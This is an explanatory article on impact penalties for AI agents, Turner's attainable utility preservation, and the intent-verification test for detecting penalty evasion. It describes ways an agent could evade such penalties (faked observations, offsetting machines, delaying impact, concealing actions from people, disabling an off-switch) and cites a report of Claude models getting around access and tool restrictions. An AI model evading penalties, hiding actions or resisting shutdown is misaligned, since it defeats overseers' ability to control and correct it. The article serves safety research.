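# Detecting penalty evasion by comparing an agent's actions with an unconstrained optimizer's choices

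## Impact penalties and why an agent would evade them

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's score for how much its actions change the world, or change what the agent itself can do. Designers hope this makes a badly chosen goal less dangerous, since an agent that loses points for large changes should choose small ones. But the penalty applies only to the change it measures, and an agent can sometimes lower the measurement without reducing the change itself, which is called penalty evasion. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed detecting it through intent verification, which treats an action as suspect when an agent with the same goal and no penalty would have no use for it.

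### Why designers would penalize impact

People who write down a goal for a machine leave out most of what they care about. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives three example goals: make paperclips, filter the spam in an account, and cure a person's cancer. A weak system will pursue these roughly as its designers expect, by improving a production line, sorting messages, or looking for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful system has other options. Shutting down the internet would filter the spam, and killing the patient would get rid of the cancer. The paperclip goal, taken literally, favours seizing the Earth's resources to make more paperclips. Nothing in the goals as written counts against these actions.

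Designers could add the missing conditions one by one (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone, don't take away people's sense of liberty), but more powerful systems need longer lists. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving the goal crude and limiting how much the system changes the world. Their general form is U = u − μR, where u scores the goal, R measures impact and μ is the weight given to impact. They want u to have an upper bound that the agent can get close to fairly easily. Otherwise the agent could accept an enormous impact in return for an enormous gain in u.

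Another, more practical reason for such a penalty is that designers often notice a mistake in an agent's goal only after watching the agent pursue it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that correcting the goal then comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. If the agent avoids drastic changes, its designers can still correct the goal and try again.

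An impact penalty depends on a definition of impact, and an action's impact can only be defined by comparison with something else. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, divides the problem into choosing a default world to compare with, measuring the difference from it, and modeling what each action would lead to. Armstrong and Levinstein use as their default the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. Turner uses what would happen if the agent did nothing now.

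### Turner's penalty

Turner's penalty is called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It applies to an agent that picks an action and receives an observation at each step. The agent has a model of the world that predicts which observations will follow which actions. Its goal utility, u_A, scores how well it has done its task on a scale from 0 to 1. One of its actions is the null action, ∅, which means doing nothing. The agent plans over a fixed period called the epoch. Turner suggests making the epoch very long, perhaps a hundred years, so that it ends well after any plan the designers would want the agent to make.

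The attainable utility of a goal is the best expected score for that goal that the agent can still reach. The score so far is like the money in someone's pocket, and attainable utility is like the money they could earn over the next year. Turner's central claim is that impact consists of changes in attainable utility, which should be measured for many goals besides the agent's own. An agent that makes one paperclip can still do nearly everything else it could do before, but one that turns the planet into paperclips can do very little else, because it has used up what the other goals would have needed. An agent that gains a lot of power becomes better at almost everything, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes that too.

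In simplified form, the penalty for an action a is

Penalty(a) = Σ_u w_u × |Q_u(a) − Q_u(∅)|

The sum runs over a set of goals u, Q_u(a) is the attainable utility of u after the agent takes action a, and w_u is the weight of that goal. The vertical bars mean that increases and decreases both add to the penalty. In Turner's full version, the set contains every goal that a computer program could express, and each extra bit of program length halves the weight. No real machine could compute that sum, so working versions use a small sample of goals. Turner and colleagues generated goals at random for agents in small grid worlds and found that as few as five could be enough to prevent side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the sum of absolute differences but replaces the attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers.

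The raw penalty means little without a scale. Turner supplies one by measuring the penalty of some trivial reference action, such as running a device that makes a single paperclip. This is the impact unit. Designers then choose a budget N, starting low and raising it until the agent does something useful. The total score of a plan is

Score = u_A − (sum of the penalties of its actions) / (N × impact unit)

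In a small example from Turner, an agent stands in a grid next to a bucket of red paint. It can do nothing, permanently paint the neighbouring square by knocking the bucket over, or enter a closet through a one-way door. Its goal is to have the square painted. The penalty covers four goals, each weighted 1/4: the square painted, the square unpainted, the agent in the closet, and the agent out of it. The budget N is 1 and the impact unit is 0.5.

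| | Do nothing (∅) | Spill the paint | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility of "square painted" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attainable utility of "square unpainted" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attainable utility of "in the closet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attainable utility of "out of the closet" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Penalty divided by 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Goal utility | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Final score | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

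Spilling the paint rules out one of the four goals, the unpainted square, so the penalty is 1/4, or 1/2 after scaling. This leaves a score of 1/2. Entering the closet rules out two goals and earns no reward. The agent therefore spills the paint and then stays where it is. The penalty allows this permanent change, as intended, because the change is the task and fits within the budget.

The same arithmetic lets designers forbid an action altogether. Goal utility never exceeds 1, so an action with a scaled penalty above 1 must end up with a negative score. Doing nothing never scores below 0, so the agent does better by doing nothing. Later actions cannot offset the penalty, because they can only add to the total penalty. Turner assigns a penalty of 1.01 to any action that has to be ruled out. This includes every action except ∅ if the impact unit is zero, since scaling the penalties would then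 mean dividing by zero. It also includes any action that the agent expects to increase the impact unit. Without that rule, the agent could reduce the scaled penalties of all its other actions by increasing the number they are divided by.

An ordinary penalty can also exceed this limit. In another of Turner's examples, the agent expects with 95% probability that a human will switch it off, which would leave it with a score of 0 on every goal. Disabling the switch would make all the goals under consideration fully attainable in those 95% of cases. The penalty is therefore 0.95, or 1.9 after scaling, which is more than achieving any goal could offset. The example depends on AUP penalizing increases in the agent's ability to achieve goals. If AUP counted only losses, Turner and colleagues note, an agent could hide from the people trying to shut it down without being penalized.

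### Where the motive comes from

The measured penalty is the only term for impact in the score. If the agent reduces the measured penalty by some amount, its score rises by that amount divided by N times the impact unit, however it does so. Suppose the agent with the paint bucket could take a preparatory step that took almost nothing off the score itself but cut the measured penalty for spilling the paint from 1/4 to 1/20. Its score would rise from 0.5 to about 0.9, even though the square would be exactly as red as before.

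The designers wanted the agent to show restraint by pursuing the goal less fully, so that its real impact stays small. Restraint usually reduces goal utility while evasion preserves all of it, so an agent that has both options will tend to score higher by evading. A stricter budget strengthens the motive to evade. In the example, the preparatory step is worth 0.4 when N is 1 and only 0.2 when N is 2. Evasion can also let the agent pursue plans that would be penalized too heavily if their impact were measured accurately.

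Other impact measures share this problem with AUP. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures tracks millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the night-time brightness at the South Pole, on the theory that any large intervention would change some of them. They add in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set those quantities as it liked, so the measure has to stop the agent before it can do that. Turner found a similar problem in earlier work on penalties for effects on the world. Penalizing the agent for everything that happens after it acts gives it a reason to stop people from doing things, but exempting what people choose to do gives it a reason to get them to do the damage.

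Turner does prove a theorem that rules out the simplest kind of evasion, in which a useful action draws no penalty at all. When the penalty covers all computable goals, any action that changes how well the agent could do at its own goal also changes how well it could do at some other goal, so every useful action draws some penalty. But the theorem gives no lower bound on that penalty, and an agent that keeps it very small can still evade the constraint. Turner acknowledges that the result does not show that every action with a large impact draws a large penalty.

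The argument for a motive also assumes that the agent plans by computing this score and searching for the plan that maximizes it. Such an agent has a motive to evade the penalty because doing so can raise its score. Turner has since rejected the idea that a reward function gives a trained system its goal. In his later view, rewards during training shape how the system behaves, but the system need not care about reward. If he is right, it is unclear whether a network trained with an impact penalty would have any motive to evade it.

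Current AI systems provide a looser parallel. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by the company's Claude models on real websites and systems. Mostly, when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It sometimes obtained data that required an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal. However, Claude was evading restrictions rather than numerical penalties, and doing so helped it finish the task, whereas the preparatory step in the paint example only makes the penalty smaller and does nothing for the goal. The cases are evidence that a capable system may go around a limit that blocks its task, but they don't show whether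 it would tamper with a measurement of its own impact.

### The known evasions

When Turner published AUP, people had already suggested several ways to cheat it. Turner listed them and added that there were probably more.

The strangest evasion is observational wireheading, in which the agent builds a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and shows it suitable observations. AUP's goals are scored on the agent's actions and observations, so the device can keep the attainable utility of every other goal exactly where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. All the differences in the penalty are then zero, and the agent can pursue its real goal without limit.

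Offsetting means undoing the measured effects of an action while keeping the reward for it. The standard example is a robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt. The robot can offset after the fact by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, so that the world looks as if it had never intervened. It can also offset before the fact by building a machine that takes the vase off the belt and later puts it back, all at the press of a button. The result is the same, but the robot doesn't have to do anything after pressing the button.

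An agent can also delay its impact until after the epoch ends, or until after the period that the attainable utilities cover, which Turner calls impact shunting. Finally, it can reduce the impact of people's reactions to what it does by hiding its actions (concealment) or by keeping people from reacting at all (clinginess).

AUP provably rules out one form of evasion, offsetting after the fact. Some earlier penalties compared the present world with one in which the agent had never acted. Under such a penalty, the robot is penalized for as long as the vase it saved stays intact, so it can end the penalty by smashing the vase. AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step. When the robot takes the vase off the belt, the alternative is leaving it there. When the robot considers putting it back, the alternative is leaving the safe vase where it is, so putting it back is a new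 change with its own penalty. The proof is that the total penalty is a sum of absolute values, so adding another term can never reduce it.

Offsetting before the fact works because of how AUP isolates each action. Take a plan to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. To calculate the penalty for walking, the agent compares opening the door and then waiting with opening the door, walking and then waiting. Both versions include opening the door and neither includes sitting down, so the penalty can depend on what the agent did earlier but not on what it does later. If a machine is already in place to cancel the effects of the next action, acting and then waiting leads to much the same position as just waiting, so the penalty is small. Wireheading also relies on preparation, since the device has to be running before the agent takes the actions that would otherwise be penalized.

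Delay is another way to evade the penalty that the proof doesn't rule out. AUP clears past penalties when the epoch ends, and it can't penalize effects that fall outside the period it examines. Turner lists as an open flaw that the penalty captures less long-term impact as the end of the epoch approaches. Timing can also distort the penalty when the agent has done nothing to exploit it. Turner and colleagues tested a simple version of AUP that compares an action with a single step of inaction. The agent would be shut down unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps. It failed the test because it could still disable the switch after waiting one step, so waiting looked almost as good as disabling. For a goal of simply staying on, at their usual discount rate, the formula gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch immediately, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250.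 Their remedy was to simulate several steps ahead before comparing, which helps only as far as the simulation reaches.

The incentive to conceal actions comes from a feature Turner considered a strength. Being switched off sets every attainable utility to 0, so any action that makes people more likely to switch the agent off carries a penalty. In the off-switch example, an agent that shuts itself down raises the chance of shutdown from 95% to 100% and incurs a penalty of 0.1. Turner hoped that such penalties would make agents careful to avoid whatever people might disapprove of. But the penalty depends on how people are likely to react, and they can't react to actions they never discover. Turner conceded that such an agent would do small bad things only when it was practically certain that nobody would notice.

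So an agent can satisfy the proof, with a total penalty that never decreases, and still evade the penalty by keeping each increase small. These tricks all seem to require at least one action that does nothing to advance the goal, and Turner looked for a remedy based on this pattern.

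## The test and the two ways to apply it

Turner's remedy starts from how an agent would behave if it cared only about its goal. Such an agent should act only when its model of the world predicts that acting will leave the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Turner concluded that every action in a plan that really serves the goal should contribute to it, and suspected that this separates ordinary plans from ones that offset their penalty in advance.

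### What the agent calculates

The test uses the goal utility u_A, the agent's model of the world, the history of actions and observations so far, the action under consideration, and the steps that remain in the epoch. It leaves out the impact penalty. The agent applies it while planning:

1. It takes an action it is considering and works out the best goal utility it could expect by the end of the epoch if it took that action now and then pursued the goal without restriction.
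2. It repeats the calculation for the null action, or for every available action, depending on the version of the test.
3. It compares the results. If the action fails, the agent gives it a scaled penalty of 1.01.

The quantity in step 1 is the attainable goal utility over the epoch. For an action a at time t, in an epoch that ends at time T, it is

Q_epoch(a) = Σ_{o_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{o_{t+1}} … max_{a_T} Σ_{o_T} u_A(h) × p(h)

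Here h is a complete history of actions and observations up to time T. The term p(h) is the product of the probabilities the model gives each observation from time t onwards, given what came before it.

The formula describes a branching tree of futures. After action a, the agent may receive any of several observations (o_t). For each one, it picks the next action that leads to the best results, then receives another observation and picks again, until the epoch ends. The maxima in the formula represent these choices. The sums average the goal utility of the history at the end of each branch, weighted by the branch's probability under the model.

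The two have to alternate because the agent can react to what it sees. Suppose it opens a crate that is equally likely to hold wire or finished paperclips. Bending the wire is worth 0.1, boxing the finished clips is worth 0.3, and the wrong choice achieves nothing. Because the agent can look before it chooses, opening the crate has an attainable goal utility of 0.2, the average of 0.1 and 0.3. If it had to choose before looking, it could expect at most 0.15.

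Each maximum assumes the agent will go on to do whatever is best for u_A, however large the impact. The formula therefore gives the prospects of an unconstrained optimizer that has just taken action a. The real agent's prospects are usually worse, because it still has a penalty to consider. The formula also scores the whole history, so paperclips the agent has already made still count, whereas the attainable utilities in the AUP penalty mostly don't depend on what the agent did earlier.

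As elsewhere in Turner's scheme, no goal utility can offset a penalty of 1.01, so the agent never follows a plan that contains a failing action. No person has to read a warning and decide what to do. Turner proved that the agent avoids such plans, but he only conjectured that every known evasion contains at least one failing action when behaviour is divided into sufficiently small actions.

### Two standards of comparison

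Turner proposed two versions of the test, which differ in what they compare the action with.

The **improvement test** compares it with doing nothing. An action a, other than ∅ itself, passes only if

Q_epoch(a) > Q_epoch(∅)

The inequality is strict, so an action that leaves the goal exactly as attainable as doing nothing fails.

The **greedy test** compares it with the unconstrained optimizer's best choice. An action passes only if

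Q_epoch(a) = max_b Q_epoch(b)

where b ranges over all the actions available at that step. Turner also allowed for a looser form in which an action passes if it comes close to the maximum, but he did not say how close. The agent may still do nothing under either version, so the greedy test leaves it a choice between the optimizer's best action and ∅.

Turner introduced the greedy test for agents whose actions are large. An action such as "go to the store and buy food" takes many movements, and some of them could be evasive even if the whole trip helps the goal. The improvement test would pass such a trip, but the greedy test might reject it because an unconstrained optimizer would make the trip without the evasive movements. Turner considered the improvement test more useful, and he later wrote that it made little sense to work with actions that large.

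To compare the versions, suppose an agent has ten steps and can make one paperclip per step, each adding 0.1 to its goal utility. At the first step it can make a clip, do nothing, or build a device that will hide its impact from the penalty. It can also work more gently, making only half a clip per step.

| First action | Attainable goal utility | Improvement test | Greedy test |
|---|---|---|---|
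| Make a clip | 1.0 | Pass | Pass |
| Make half a clip by the gentler method | 0.95 | Pass | Fail, unless the margin is at least 0.05 |
| Do nothing (∅) | 0.9 | Always allowed | Always allowed |
| Build the evasion device | 0.9 | Fail | Fail |

Making a clip leaves nine steps to make nine more, so the agent can still reach 1.0. If it does nothing, it can reach only 0.9. Building the device also uses a step, and an unconstrained optimizer would have no penalty for the device to reduce, so the maximum is again 0.9. Both versions flag the device, but it fails the improvement test only because the inequality is strict and building it ties with doing nothing. If building the device took two steps, the maximum would be 0.8 and it would fail clearly.

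The comparison always starts from the agent's current position. If the agent makes three clips and then idles for a step, the maximum it can still reach is 0.9. Making a clip at the fifth step keeps that maximum at 0.9, while doing nothing lowers it to 0.8. Making the clip passes both versions of the test, so earlier idleness doesn't count against later work.

The two versions give different results for the gentler method. It is better than doing nothing but worse than the optimizer's choice, so it passes the improvement test and fails the exact greedy test. A looser greedy test would allow it, but the margin has to stay below 0.1 or the device would pass too. If an epoch had a million steps, each with a millionth of the goal utility at stake, the margin would have to be below a millionth. A margin wide enough to allow careful work could then also allow many wasted steps.

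### Which objections apply to which test

Readers of Turner's 2018 post often confused the two versions. One commenter said they understood intent verification only after realizing that it compares each action with doing nothing rather than with the optimal plan. That describes the improvement test but not the greedy test. Several objections from that discussion also apply to only one version.

Stuart Armstrong objected that any plan short of the optimal one must contain suboptimal actions, which the greedy test rejects. Turner answered that some suboptimal actions are still better than doing nothing, as when an agent makes one paperclip although it could make more. The improvement test allows those actions. Armstrong's objection applies to this test only if dividing the plan into smaller steps reveals an action that is no better than doing nothing, which he argued would happen.

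Another commenter pointed out that in a predictable world, an agent with plenty of time can often get exactly the same result by starting its plan now or one step later. Starting now is then no better than doing nothing, so the agent must wait until the last moment when it can still finish. Turner agreed that this would happen in such worlds but did not expect them to be common.

This objection applies only to the improvement test. When starting now and waiting are equally good, both are best choices, so the greedy test allows either. Turner's paint example has the problem if the square only has to be red by the end of the epoch and several steps remain. Spilling the paint now and waiting one step both leave a goal utility of 1 attainable, so the improvement test flags the action that the AUP penalty was set up to permit. The paperclip agent avoids the problem because it makes one fewer clip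 for each step it waits. Uncertainty can also help, because even a small risk that the agent will lose its chance makes acting now strictly better.

A different weakness of the greedy test is that the optimizer's best action may be dangerous. If the best way to make paperclips begins with seizing control of a factory, the agent can choose only between seizing the factory and doing nothing. The ordinary impact penalty should rule out the seizure, so the agent does nothing. Turner suggested that the agent could follow the optimal plan until its impact became too large, and perhaps keep repeating the harmless opening stages. A commenter, ofer, replied that a plan that begins with something unsafe has no harmless opening stages. Turner thought there might still be useful steps before any seizure was complete, but called this speculation.

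Ofer also raised a problem that affects both tests. The formula assumes that after the present action the agent will behave as an unconstrained optimizer. Suppose the optimizer would seize control at the next opportunity, whatever the agent does now. Ordinary work then passes the improvement test only if it is part of the seizure or if its benefits last afterwards. A finished paperclip passes because it still counts towards the total, but the improvement test flags preparation for a modest plan that the optimizer would abandon, because that preparation adds nothing to the total. The greedy test also flags the preparation, because it is not the seizure. Turner replied that there should often be something more productive to do than nothing. That may be true for a particular task, depending on what the optimizer could do next, but the argument for the test does not establish it.

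### Armstrong's three policies

Armstrong described to Turner three ways an agent can pursue u_A. It can do so without limits, with honest restraint that keeps its real impact small, or while evading the penalty, in his example by releasing a second agent to do the work. He then raised the central difficulty, which is how the test distinguishes honest restraint from evasion.

Restraint and evasion are hard to tell apart because an unconstrained optimizer would choose neither. Restraint gives up some goal utility to keep impact down, and evasion uses time or resources on something that only a penalized agent needs. If the test were whether an optimizer would follow the whole policy, both would fail and only unlimited pursuit of the goal would pass.

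In the paperclip example, suppose the machine damages the workshop slightly while making the first four clips and much more after that, and the evasion device keeps the later damage out of the penalty. The penalties below are already scaled.

| Policy | Goal utility | Real damage | Measured penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits: make ten clips | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Restraint: make four clips, then stop | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
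| Evasion: build the device, then make nine clips | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Without intent verification, the agent evades the penalty because evasion has the highest score, 0.8. With verification, the device fails at the first step under either version, and the extra penalty of 1.01 lowers the evasive policy's score to −0.21. Working without limits passes both versions at every step, but the ordinary penalty keeps its score below 0. Restraint also passes, because each of its four clips is what the optimizer would make at that point, and the null action the agent takes afterwards is always allowed. Restraint therefore becomes the best policy, with a score of 0.3.

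The test can separate restraint from evasion, even though an optimizer would choose neither, because it judges actions one at a time and exempts ∅. An agent can show restraint by stopping early, but evasion requires an extra action.

The test separates evasion from restraint when restraint means doing less of the task, but not when it means taking extra care. Suppose the agent could spend the first step laying a mat that protects the workshop from the machine. It could then still attain 0.9, the same as if it had done nothing or built the evasion device. Both versions of the test flag the mat. The mat prevents damage while the device only hides it, but the formula has no term for real damage, so it can't distinguish the two.

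Turner partly answered cases like this by pointing out that an agent that causes harm may be switched off, which would reduce its goal utility. If people would stop the machine on seeing the damage, laying the mat protects the later clips and passes the improvement test. Armstrong replied that the careful action is then the optimal one. His reply is sound for the three policies, because an unconstrained optimizer would lay the mat too. Turner's answer covers care that serves the goal, but not care that the agent takes only because of the penalty. Concealing the damage from people might also protect the later clips, and would then pass the test for the same reason.

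Turner accepted that the test might be too strict but preferred that to one that was too lax, because he thought stopping evasion was the harder part and designers could relax the test afterwards. Ofer objected by comparing it to a filter that accepts actions at random. Such a filter blocks every evasion if it accepts almost nothing. Raising the proportion it accepts makes it more lenient but never useful, because it doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. The comparison shows that blocking evasions is no evidence for a test unless the test also lets useful work through. Ofer was not suggesting that intent verification is random, and in the paperclip example it does let some useful work through. Relaxing the test would not help with the mat, because any standard based on attainable goal utility alone gives the mat and the device the same result.

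### What formal definitions of intention add

Despite its name, the "intent verification" test measures only how much an action helps the goal, not why the agent acts. Other researchers have tried to define an agent's reasons directly, using the utility that the agent actually maximizes. For a penalized agent, that utility is its score including the penalty.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, first define an agent as intending an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected at least as much utility from it as from any other available action. On this definition, a score-maximizing agent intends whatever it chooses. It intends evasion if it can build the device and restraint if it can't, so the definition does not separate the two. The definition becomes the exact greedy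 test if the goal utility u_A replaces the full score. If doing nothing is also the only alternative considered, the definition becomes the improvement test, except that it lets ties pass. Turner's test therefore checks whether an agent with only the goal could have intended the action.

Their second definition concerns the outcomes an agent acts to affect. Imagine that an outcome was going to take the same value whatever the agent did, namely the value that its chosen action would give it. If some alternative would then be at least as good, the agent chose its action in order to affect that outcome. In symbols, an agent that does a intends to affect a set of outcomes O if O belongs to a smallest possible set O′ for which

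EU(a) ≤ max_{a′ ∈ REF} EU(a′, with O′ fixed as it would be under a)

EU is expected utility, and REF is a reference set of alternatives chosen by whoever applies the definition. The larger set O′ allows for an agent with several reasons, and requiring O′ to be as small as possible excludes irrelevant side effects.

Here the alternative is working without limits, and the outcome is the measured penalty. The restrained agent stops at four clips and scores 0.3. If the measured penalty were fixed at 0.1, making ten clips would score 0.9 and the agent would have no reason to stop at four, so it intends to affect the measured penalty. Evasion scores 0.8, and ten clips would again score 0.9 with the penalty fixed at 0.1, so the evader also intends to affect it. The definition therefore does not distinguish between the two policies.

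The result changes if the model includes real damage as a separate variable. Under restraint, the damage is 0.1. If the damage were fixed at that level and no device hid it, the measured penalty would also be 0.1 and making ten clips would score 0.9, so the restrained agent intends to affect the damage. Under evasion, the damage is 1.1. If that damage were going to happen anyway, making ten clips without the device would score −0.1 and the agent would still prefer to evade, so it does not intend to affect the damage. The definition can therefore separate the two policies, but only with a variable for real damage. Designers who could measure real damage reliably during deployment could penalize it directly and would have less need to detect evasion.

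The choice of variables matters in the same way in one of the paper's examples. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a loop where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, that person also intends his death. A model with one variable for "impact" would similarly hide the difference between reducing damage and reducing the measurement of damage.

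The result also depends on the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs with the same pay, who takes the one that would impress his girlfriend over the one that would please his parents. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. They suggest that doing nothing is often a natural alternative, but using it in the paperclip example removes any sign of evasion. If four clips were going to appear anyway, doing nothing would score 0.4, more than the 0.3 for restraint. If nine were going to appear, it would score 0.9, more than the 0.8 for evasion. By this test, both agents then intend only to make clips.

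Under the paper's third definition, an agent intends to bring about a particular result, such as a low penalty, if it intends to affect the relevant variable, considers that result possible, and expects no other possible value of the variable to be better. In the paperclip example, each policy has only one possible result, so this definition adds nothing.

The earlier definition causes problems when outcomes are uncertain, as *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows. In its example, a recommender system earns utility when a user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the system, but the system can't influence whether this happens. Under the earlier definition, the system intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, but doesn't intend the viewing that its recommendations actually cause.

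Ward and colleagues repair this in three stages. In the first, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good as the one it chose. The second version allows for several outcomes that matter only together, such as the different benefits someone might get from giving to charity. In the third, the agent intends an outcome only in the circumstances where securing it was part of the reason for acting. The formal definition applies this to whole policies and requires both the set of outcomes and the set of circumstances to be as small as possible. An agent can therefore intend an outcome only if it believes its decision is a cause of that outcome.

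Suppose the sensor behind the paperclip agent's penalty sometimes breaks by chance and gives a low reading. Neither agent intends the low reading on those days, since it would happen anyway, but both intend it on other days, because it is their reason for stopping early or for building the device. The refinement identifies more precisely when each agent intends the low reading, but telling the agents apart still requires the variable for real damage.

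The definition also excludes foreseen side effects. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would have started the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Similarly, the evading agent makes clips and hides their effect on the workshop, but the damage is not one of its reasons for acting. A check for whether an agent intends harm would therefore not flag the evader. A useful check would have to detect an intention to lower the measured penalty without a matching intention to limit the damage.

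Designers often can't inspect an agent's beliefs or utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. An observer makes an outcome certain, and if the agent then changes its policy, it intended that outcome. They prove that this agrees with the definition based on beliefs when the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and switches policy only for a strict gain. In a test on GPT-4, they told the model to make a user say "banana", and it kept steering the conversation towards the word. It stopped once the user had said "banana", but carried on if the user said "apple".

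Guaranteeing the paperclip agents a low penalty would make both switch to ten clips, so it would not tell them apart. Fixing the real damage would tell them apart, because the restrained agent would stop holding back with the damage held at 0.1, while the evader would go on building its device with the damage held at 1.1. Designers could run this experiment in a simulated workshop, where they know the true damage and can set it, but they would have to interpret the results carefully. For example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that mentioning C-4 may instead have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was, or shifted its balance between being helpful and being harmless.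 An experiment on the workshop agent could likewise change what it believes about its penalty as well as the outcome under study.

Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), connects these ideas to impact penalties through the concept of an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable if, under every optimal policy, its expected utility would change when that variable alone took the value it would have had under a different decision. Carey notes that applying an impact penalty to a variable that a policy affects creates this incentive, because the agent then gains by keeping the variable close to its baseline. In the paperclip example, an agent that can build the device has this incentive over the measured penalty, and so does an agent that can only stop early. The incentive shows that an agent would gain from a low penalty,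 but it can't be used to tell whether the agent will get one honestly.

Carey also divides intention into two kinds. A policy has additive intent towards a variable, which matches the earlier definitions, if a worse policy would catch up when given the better policy's effect on that variable. It has subtractive intent if it would do as badly as the worse policy without that effect. Compared with working without limits, which scores −0.2, both restraint and evasion show subtractive intent towards the measured penalty, because if the penalty rose to 1.2, restraint would score −0.8 and evasion −0.3. If the real damage rose to 1.2 instead, restraint would again score −0.8, but evasion would still score 0.8 because the device hides the damage. Here too, only the variable for real damage separates the two policies.

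The thesis has one concept, the impact incentive, that distinguishes evasion from restraint without referring to the agent's reasons. An agent has an impact incentive over a variable if every optimal policy can move that variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. If the baseline is doing nothing and the chosen distance is 0.5, an agent whose best policy is evasion has an impact incentive over the damage because it moves the damage by 1.1, whereas an agent whose best policy is restraint has none because it moves the damage by only 0.1. But applying the concept again depends on measuring the damage itself.

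Designers could remove the motive for evasion, instead of detecting it, by scoring the agent as though its decision could not influence the measured penalty. This would also remove the agent's reason for restraint. With the penalty fixed whatever it did, the paperclip agent would gain nothing by building the device, but it would make all ten clips. Carey describes this method for other sensitive variables. A recommender, for example, could be rewarded for the clicks a user would have made if the recommendations had left the user's opinions unchanged, so it would gain nothing by manipulating those opinions.

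## Evasion by building devices

Turner's test relies on catching steps that don't help the agent achieve its goal, and leaves the motive for evasion in place. Most known evasions require the agent to build something, which takes steps, so the test should work well against them. Turner and his readers worked through several cases, all thought experiments, in the comments on his 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Some of their conclusions follow from the formula once the case is fully specified, while others are guesses about what a capable agent could build.

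### Faked observations

In observational wireheading, the agent builds a device that can show it observations chosen to keep the penalty at zero. The device does not interfere while the agent pursues u_A and would act only if the agent switched to another goal. The agent never switches, but the device still affects the penalty, which depends on how well the agent could pursue another goal if it tried. Turner first heard of this evasion from Daniel Demski during a visit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

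For the paperclip agent, a step spent on this device produces no clip, so it fails both versions, as the evasion device did in the earlier example. Turner expected the device to take many small actions to set up, and a single failure rules out the whole plan.

The improvement test and the greedy test can give different results if the agent can do everything in one large action. Suppose it can release a system that takes over the world on its behalf and also fakes the observations. This is far better for the goal than doing nothing, so it passes the improvement test. Turner argued that the greedy test would still reject it, since an unconstrained optimizer would take over the world without spending resources on the fakery. A takeover without the fakery would pass the greedy test, but the ordinary penalty would then apply to it. This argument assumes that the fakery uses some resources. If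 it used none, the two takeovers would be equally good for the goal and the greedy test would allow both.

The verdict also depends on how the goal utility u_A is defined. Like the other goals, u_A is scored on the agent's actions and observations. If it rises whenever the agent sees a paperclip, an unconstrained optimizer would want a device that shows it paperclips, so building the display would pass both versions. Only the parts that recognize and imitate other goals would still be waste. Armstrong pointed out that a goal scored on actions and observations can still concern the real world, for example by scoring the agent's best guess of how many paperclips exist. An agent that built the display itself would know not to believe it, so the steps would fail as Turner expected.

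### Machines that undo their own effects

In the standard example of offsetting in advance, a robot builds a machine that lifts a vase off a conveyor belt and later puts it back. Suppose ten vases come down the belt, one per step, and the robot earns 0.1 for each one it lifts off. It can lift them by hand or first spend a step fitting a machine with an arm that returns them. One vase goes past while it fits the arm, so the most it can still earn is 0.9. Doing nothing for a step would also leave 0.9, and lifting the vase would leave 1.0, so both versions flag the step.

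Neither version flags pressing the button. Once the machine is in place, pressing the button earns 0.1, the same as lifting the vase by hand. If the factory already had such a machine, the robot could use it from the start without failing the test. The AUP penalty would stay small too, because the vase would end up broken just as if the robot had done nothing. This follows from the formula, which is calculated forward from the agent's present position and doesn't account for how the machine got there.

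Turner accepted that the test lets some offsetting through and saw this as an advantage. A driver who suddenly does nothing on a highway will crash, so AUP heavily penalizes every ordinary movement of the steering wheel. Turner suggested that an agent whose goal is to drive people around could build a self-driving car and start it with a single action. Starting the car and then doing nothing would be safe, because the car steers itself. The steering offsets the danger of setting a car in motion, but it also delivers the passenger, so Turner expected the plan to pass the improvement test.

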